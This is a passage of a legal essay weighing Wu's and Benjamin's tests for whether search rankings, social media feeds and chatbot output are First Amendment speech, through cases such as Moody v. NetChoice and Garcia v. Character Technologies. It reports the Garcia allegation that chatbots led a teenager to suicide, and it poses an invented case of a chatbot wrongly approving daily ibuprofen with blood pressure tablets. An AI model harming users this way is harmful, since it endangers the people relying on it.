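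Wu replies that a search engine is an advanced index. A newspaper endorses its articles and usually commissions them, so people naturally say "Look what The Washington Post said about X yesterday." Nobody talks that way about Google when a search turns up someone else's site. Google has also repeatedly denied responsibility for the sites it links to when that gave it immunity from lawsuits. In Wu's view, a newspaper also tries to persuade its readers, while Google gives someone who searches for "who was Walter Pater" its best guess at what they want.

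Wu is right that the linked pages are not Google's speech, but Benjamin's argument does not require them to be, because the message he has in mind is the ranking. *Turner* is a problem for Wu here, because the Court called the cable operator a speaker even though it saw little risk that viewers would think the operator endorsed the broadcast stations it carried. Wu can still reply that a cable operator knows which stations it has picked, whereas nobody at Google has picked most of the results, and this is a better argument than the one about what people say.

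He also allows some exceptions. Content that Google or Bing produces and endorses will sometimes be speech, and some specialized searches are more carefully curated than the main one. If a state ordered search engines to block pages it considered treasonous, courts would have to examine the order, mainly because of the rights of the sites and the people searching. Bracha similarly accepts free speech claims that defend users and the sites in the index. Whose rights count matters in practice, because an order to treat rivals fairly might annoy Google without making the results worse for its users, and Wu does not think the owner's annoyance is enough to support a free speech claim.

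Wu objects that Benjamin's test would make the design of home appliances speech under the First Amendment. If "quality" and "usefulness" are ideas, he argues, the people who designed his coffeemaker conveyed them too. He cites the website of its manufacturer, Krups, which promised "Precision, Perfection, Passion."

Wu's objection confuses having a quality with making a judgment about it. A good coffeemaker is useful, but it only makes coffee, even though the slogan on the Krups website is a communication. A magazine that ranks coffeemakers tells its readers which ones are useful, which is clearly speech, and a search ranking is more like the magazine. Wu's objection works better against appliances that convey information to their users, so the car alarm is the harder example for Benjamin.

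### Vandalism and assassination

Wu also argues that Benjamin's test covers far too much. A political assassination sends a message that almost everyone understands, and so does some vandalism, as in Robert Post's example of a slogan on a bus. Wu quotes Post, who wrote in 1995 that the *Spence* test "is transparently and manifestly false." If Benjamin's test restates *Spence*, the criticism applies to it too.

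The limit on general laws provides much of an answer. A murder statute applies to every killer, whatever he meant to express, so prosecutors can convict an assassin without anyone deciding whether the killing communicated an idea. Campbell generalizes this point, arguing that when conduct is not itself expressive, First Amendment coverage depends on whether the government is using a rule that targets speech, not on whether an otherwise valid rule happens to burden someone's expression. In his own article, Wu similarly says that judges often leave the First Amendment out of a case when a law aims at some evil far removed from speech.

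One case that does not fit is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who had burned his draft card. The Supreme Court accepted that the burning was expressive. It upheld the law because the government had valid reasons for it that were unrelated to expression, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Expressive Conduct* explains. But the justices did test the law first, which Post said no court would do for the man with the spray paint. The difference may be the one Wu draws between arson and flag burning. Congress had banned the destruction of draft cards in 1965, when protesters were burning them, whereas few people think vandalism laws are a way of silencing critics.

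General laws also explain contracts, perjury and criminal solicitation poorly. A vandalism statute would apply even if the paint on the bus spelled nothing, but contract law applies because of what people said to each other. Wu's idea that some words perform an act explains these cases better than any of the limits Benjamin lists, so Benjamin's test probably needs an exception for such words.

These points give Wu little support on search results. A law dictating which pages Google must put first would regulate the ranking itself, and would look more like the right-of-reply law in *Tornillo* than like a murder statute. Antitrust law is harder to classify because the statute is general, but an order enforcing it might address rankings.

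### Zhang v. Baidu

A federal court in New York took up the question within a year of the two articles. A group of New York residents who wrote in favor of democracy in China had sued Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine. They alleged that Baidu, at the Chinese government's behest, was blocking their work and anything else about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests from its U.S. search results. Google and Bing listed the same material. The plaintiffs brought eight claims, mostly under civil rights and antidiscrimination laws, and asked for $16 million.

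Furman (2014), in *Zhang et al v. Baidu.Com Inc. et al*, dismissed the suit, writing that the Supreme Court's decisions "all but" compelled this result. He began with *Tornillo* and the parade case, which he read to mean that the government may not tell private speakers what to include when they speak about public issues, even if the speakers did not create the material and have no coherent message. He cited Benjamin, along with Volokh and Falk, for a "strong argument" that the First Amendment protects search results from most lawsuits and regulation, and again for the point that using an algorithm makes no difference. Furman found it curious that Baidu's lawyers had mentioned neither this scholarship nor *Search King*.

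But Furman did not settle the debate between Benjamin and Wu. He said he had no need to, because the plaintiffs themselves accused Baidu of a conscious decision to disfavor certain political expression. He also left open whether general laws such as antitrust law apply to search engines without raising a First Amendment question, and noted that Benjamin, as well as Volokh and Falk, had written on that question.

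This makes the case a weaker test of the two theories than it first appears. Wu counts consciously curated content as a speech product, so he could probably accept that Baidu's alleged blocking was speech. As in *Search King*, the dispute was about people singling out particular material, not about the ordinary working of an algorithm. The facts also fit Benjamin's theory somewhat awkwardly. Users can't tell when a page is missing from a list of results, so the alleged blocking resembles the undisclosed editing that he thought courts might leave outside the First Amendment. Furman also held that it made no difference whether Baidu was acting on China's behalf, although a company that follows a government's instructions may be sending the government's message rather than its own.

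Whitney, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers *Zhang* the lower-court decision that most fully explains why a search engine is like an editor, but is not persuaded by the analogy. Whitney thinks courts should decide what the First Amendment covers by asking what free speech is for, instead of relying on "a collection of ill-suited analogies." Benjamin also wanted more than an analogy, but he looked in the cases, rather than in theory, for a reason to count both newspapers and search results as speech.

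### A program that writes like Tolstoy

Kaminski found Benjamin's argument about search results convincing, and took *Zhang* as a sign that judges would agree. But she has doubts about using an intentional human speaker as the test for everything else. She thinks the test may cover too much, because a company can turn an action into speech by claiming that it had a substantive message. Benjamin's requirement that the audience be able to recognize the message partly answers this objection, though companies can often make their message recognizable by announcing that they are editors.

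She also thinks the test may cover too little. Her example is a "Tolstoy Bot," a program that independently writes novels readers cannot distinguish from a human author's. If no person meaningfully helped choose the novels' content, Benjamin's test might leave them outside the First Amendment, and the government could then ban them without heightened scrutiny. Readers would lose as much as if the government had banned Tolstoy, and would regard the ban as censorship.

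Benjamin could reply that a publisher would be speaking by choosing one of the novels. That argument would protect a bookshop or a magazine, but not a program that wrote a different story for each reader without anyone selecting it. Wu's exception for censorship might protect such stories better, since it depends on the government's motive and not on who wrote them.

Some categories of unprotected speech, such as incitement, depend on what the speaker intended. Kaminski asks how a court would apply such a requirement to a program if the First Amendment covered its output. She suggests considering the interests of readers and listeners as well as speakers, which would explain why banning the Tolstoy Bot's novels is troubling. But a test based only on what audiences value would raise Wu's problem again, because people also want accurate directions and working car alarms.

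## How the two arguments apply to social media feeds and chatbots

When Facebook hides a post that breaks its written rules, people at the company have decided what sort of post to hide. When an app shows a teenager more of whatever she has been watching, people at the company have decided much less, and nobody at a chatbot company has decided what the chatbot will tell her. American judges have considered all three situations since 2024, and they have been less sure that something is speech when a person has chosen less of the message.

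### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media companies from suppressing what the states' politicians saw as conservative opinion. The Texas law forbade the biggest platforms to remove or demote a post because of its viewpoint. The Florida law, among other things, forbade them to demote posts by or about political candidates. Both required a company to tell users why it had removed their posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law on hold because it thought a platform exercises editorial judgment when it removes a post. The Fifth Circuit held that content moderation is "not speech", which is close to Wu's 2013 view of Twitter.

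In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to set aside both appeals court decisions. NetChoice had asked the courts to strike down the laws entirely, but neither appeals court had compared the laws' unconstitutional uses with their acceptable ones. The laws might also apply to Gmail's filters or to Uber, and nobody had worked out how they would affect those services. The justices sent the cases back so that the lower courts could make that comparison.

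Justice Elena Kagan, whose 1996 article Wu had relied on, went further, writing for five justices that the Fifth Circuit had seriously misunderstood how the law applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Both companies publish rules against content such as hate speech and vaccine misinformation, and write algorithms to enforce them. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech. Kagan compared this to the editing in *Tornillo*, *Turner* and the parade case, and concluded that the companies were making "expressive choices." Texas could not override those choices just because it wanted a different mix of opinions.

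Her reasoning contradicts much of Wu's account of conduits. Wu had given weight to how far removed a company is from the content it carries, but she thought it made no difference that the platforms let most posts through, or that users would not blame Facebook for the views in any single post. She did suggest that a company carrying private messages may exercise too little editorial choice to create anything expressive, and Wu and Benjamin would both agree with her about that.

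Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, called everything beyond the failure of NetChoice's broad challenge "nonbinding dicta," meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and that later courts need not follow. He also complained that the companies had not disclosed how their algorithms work. His point about dicta is technically reasonable, since the Court could have sent the cases back without discussing Facebook. But Kagan wrote the passage to guide the courts that were getting the cases back, and lower-court judges rarely disregard guidance from five justices. A more important limit on the passage is that she was writing about two feeds, and only on "the current record."

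In *Content Moderation and the First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Benjamin recalled his 2013 argument that algorithmic editing is speech, and wrote that in *Moody* the Court "squarely so stated" about social media platforms. He is right that people can speak through software that carries out their choices, which is the main step in his argument. But Kagan's examples were rules about which views and subjects a company disfavors. Benjamin's argument about search engines relied on engineers' judgments about what is useful, and *Moody* does not establish that such judgments are enough to make the results speech.

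In the same post, he acknowledged that striking down laws about algorithms is "a striking, and arguably unsettling, prospect." Courts could limit the effect by excluding monopolists from the First Amendment's coverage, but *Tornillo* is an obvious obstacle. The Court there discussed concerns about concentrated newspaper ownership at length and with some sympathy, but still struck down the law. Monopoly can count after a court finds that the First Amendment applies, when it decides whether the law is constitutional. Kagan explained that the cable law in *Turner* survived because it was meant to protect competition rather than to change what people said.

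### Wu's response

Wu replied the same week in a *New York Times* essay. He had doubts about the Florida and Texas laws, but he thought the Court had gone out of its way to protect millions of algorithmic decisions by "blithely assuming" they are like a newspaper editor's. In his view, judges had turned a protection for dissenters into a way for companies to attack nearly any law about the movement of information. He cited *Sorrell* (the pharmacy records case) and a ruling that blocked a California law against tracking children online. He also thought *Moody* would weaken the government's long-standing power to make common carriers, such as railroads, serve everyone without discrimination. He expected laws on artificial intelligence to be challenged next.

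Wu's 2024 newspaper essay does not mention communicative tools or a functionality doctrine, though its short length may explain the omission. In it he asked courts to change course, whereas in 2013 he had said he was describing what they already did.

Wu also overstated the decision when he wrote that it protects curation "even when that curation involves no human judgment." People at Facebook and YouTube had written the rules that Kagan discussed, and she expressly did not decide about other kinds of feed. Wu also worried that TikTok would use the First Amendment to defeat a federal law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it, but in January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld the law. His examples about privacy and children are harder to answer.

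First Amendment coverage can also weaken the companies' protection from liability. Section 230, the federal statute Wu had cited in discussing Twitter, generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* explains that in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit reasoned that the statute does not protect a platform's curation if that curation is the platform's own speech under *Moody*. Wu had pointed out in 2013 that Google disclaimed responsibility for other people's sites when that brought it immunity. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, a company would have to choose between claiming its curation as its own speech and claiming immunity for it. The court's inference is open to dispute, because Congress wrote the statute partly to protect companies that make decisions about other people's material.

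### Feeds that follow the user

In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and give people whatever they seem to want. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, explained in a separate opinion why such algorithms might be different. She wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows users more of what they have already clicked on. She was also unsure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine which posts are hateful.

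This is close to Wu's rule of thumb that the more information a recommendation program gives users about themselves, the more it is a tool. The footnote is the part of *Moody* that most helps his argument, but his essay does not mention it.

Benjamin's 2013 answer was that the cable operators in *Turner* chose channels partly by guessing what their customers wanted, and the Court still treated them as speakers. Zhao, in *TikTok After Moody*, replies that even an operator who picks channels for their popularity knows something about what is on them, and that the choice is still a person's. According to the Illinois attorney general, TikTok's engineers gave their system the single goal of keeping users engaged, and gave it only records of how people had interacted with videos, such as likes and viewing histories, with nothing about the videos themselves. Zhao would therefore ask whether a system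 ranks items by their own features. If it does not, he thinks no person's preference about content can reach the viewer. He adds that if "relevant to you" were a message, a plain list of the newest posts might count as speech too.

The test is appealing because a court could check what goes into the system without understanding how it works. But a program that learns from viewing records that a boy likes fishing videos may show him the same feed as one that reads the captions, and it is not obvious why only one of those feeds should be speech. TikTok also removes videos that break its rules, so what a viewer sees depends on both moderation and recommendation. The legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the kind of algorithm in Kagan's footnote barely exists.

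Benjamin's position is less fixed than the *Turner* argument suggests. Zhao quotes him as writing in 2013 that it would be "tenable" to exclude outputs "that do not reflect human decisionmaking" from First Amendment coverage, and that this distinction might become important in the future.

### What courts have done with personalized feeds

In October 2024, fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok over features that they said harm young users. By Zhao's count, at least ten have defeated its motions to dismiss. A New York judge, citing *Moody*, said the complaint was about "the editorial choices of the user." A North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person could take the feed to reflect the user's choices rather than the company's expression. Several other judges avoided deciding whether the feed is TikTok's expression, reasoning that features like endless scrolling can do harm whatever the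 videos contain, or that the First Amendment does not protect lying to customers.

At this stage judges assume that the states' factual claims are true, so TikTok may still be able to prove that its system takes account of content. The rulings are also in tension with *Anderson*, in which the Third Circuit ruled against TikTok because its recommendations were its own expression, whereas the North Carolina court ruled against it because they might not be.

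A California law goes further and forbids companies to give minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused to block that part of the law. It said some personalized feeds may be expressive, but that this depends on facts NetChoice had not sufficiently shown. It also said NetChoice could not make the argument on behalf of its members, because their algorithms all work differently. The court did block a rule against showing minors how many likes a post has received, which it considered a restriction on content. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the judges read *Moody* as having "left open the outer limits" of which feeds are expressive. EPIC, a privacy group, had filed a brief supporting California.

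Google, Meta and TikTok then sought their own order blocking the law, and Judge Edward Davila denied it in August 2026, as MediaPost's *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says* (2026) reported. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, the ruling's central idea is that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech. The ruling goes further than the Ninth Circuit, which had only found the evidence insufficient, and is about as close as a court has come to adopting Wu's rule of thumb.

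Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, objected that the ruling protects a company when it blocks speech but not when it recommends it. The distinction makes some sense, because a company needs a standard to remove a post but may not need one to repeat a user's habits. But it fits poorly with *Tornillo*, where the Court protected an editor's choice of what to print as well as what to leave out. Calling these feeds a "mirror" also understates what they do, since the Ninth Circuit noted that websites personalize them to keep people on the site and bring them back.

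Still, having a purpose is different from sending a message. A casino arranges its slot machines to keep people playing, and few would call the arrangement speech. Benjamin would have to say that the feed communicates a message to the viewer, perhaps "you will probably enjoy this." That is fairly close to the message he thinks a search ranking communicates, that a page is probably worth reading.

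### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A chatbot writes new sentences instead of arranging other people's. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text which words are likely to come next. The model's makers cannot list in advance what it will write.

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself. She alleged that the company's chatbots, one of which played a character from *Game of Thrones*, had led him to do it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. She was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage," but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right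 to receive the output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

The free speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have long dismissed similar claims against other media. The criticism of the order's depth is fair, but Conway asked a good question. Benjamin's test also requires a court to ask it, because under that test words count as speech only if a person chose to send them. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges.

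The company's reliance on listeners was unusual, but Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, could see why it might emphasize them. A company that claims a chatbot's words as its own speech will find it harder to deny responsibility for them. The right to receive information is also well supported by precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, and the justices relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign senders. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that Americans may encounter ideas "regardless of source." The propaganda had human authors, but a right like this would still protect people who read the output of the novel-writing program that worried Kaminski.

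The listener's right is a weaker defense in a case like Garcia's, because it exists for the listener's benefit and the company was using it against the family of a listener who, they said, had died because of the output he received. It makes more sense against a government that wants to keep output from willing readers. For example, a FIRE representative said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without protection, the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. The First Amendment could also block that law under Wu's theory, since he would apply it whenever the government is trying to suppress an idea.

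In 2023 Benjamin said his argument extended to language models because they are still programs made by humans. The line he had called tenable in 2013 would still exclude output that reflects no human decision, so a court would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Barthold lists the choices companies make about training data, the aims they train a model to pursue, and guardrails, which limit what it will say. A guardrail against racist jokes is much like one of Facebook's rules, but the choice of training data is only distantly connected to any particular sentence the model produces.

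### A medical question

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot which blood pressure tablets she takes and asks whether she can use ibuprofen every day. The chatbot answers yes, without mentioning that the combination can damage the kidneys. She falls ill and sues the company. This case is invented, and the analysis below applies the two tests to it rather than reporting something Wu or Benjamin has written.

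Wu would probably see no First Amendment question. The program used facts she had supplied to do a job for her, and the nearest comparison is a patient suing a doctor over careless advice, although nobody at the company exercised any judgment about her. The answer differs from the mushroom guide in *Winter* because she asked about her own tablets and the answer was for her alone, though the program did learn from text written for the general public. If a state instead forbade chatbots to mention abortion pills, Wu would look at the state's motive and might well reach the opposite result with the same program.

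Under Benjamin's test, the answer is clearly a message that she could receive. Whether a person chose to send it depends on how the company built the program. If its medical staff had written guidance on painkillers and trained the model to follow it, the answer would convey their judgment, much as a ranking conveys its engineers' judgment. If the model learned the answer from text that nobody at the company had read, the company chose little beyond offering a program that answers questions. Benjamin's 2023 view favors coverage in both situations, while the line he called tenable in 2013 leaves room to deny it in the second. The slightly odd result is that a company strengthens its First Amendment claim by taking more care with medical answers. Coverage would not necessarily defeat her lawsuit, since patients win malpractice cases even though doctors' advice is also speech.

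Some scholars would give up the comparison with editors. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) describes an article by Kyle Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein, who think the comparison distorts the debate about regulating platforms. Austin and Levy's *Speech Certainty* (2025) offers a simpler rule for programs that learn from data. Under this rule, the chatbot's answer to the woman was not the company's speech, because nobody at the company knew what the chatbot would tell her. A judge could apply this rule without deciding what counts as a function or how much human involvement is enough.

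The same rule would let a state ban chatbot essays that criticize the governor, unless courts added something like Wu's exception for censorship or a right for readers. The rule is also hard to reconcile with *Moody*. A company that uses software to remove millions of posts a quarter cannot know what each one says, and much of this software now learns from data too. Barrett thought the First Amendment could protect the removals anyway, as long as people had decided what the software should look for.
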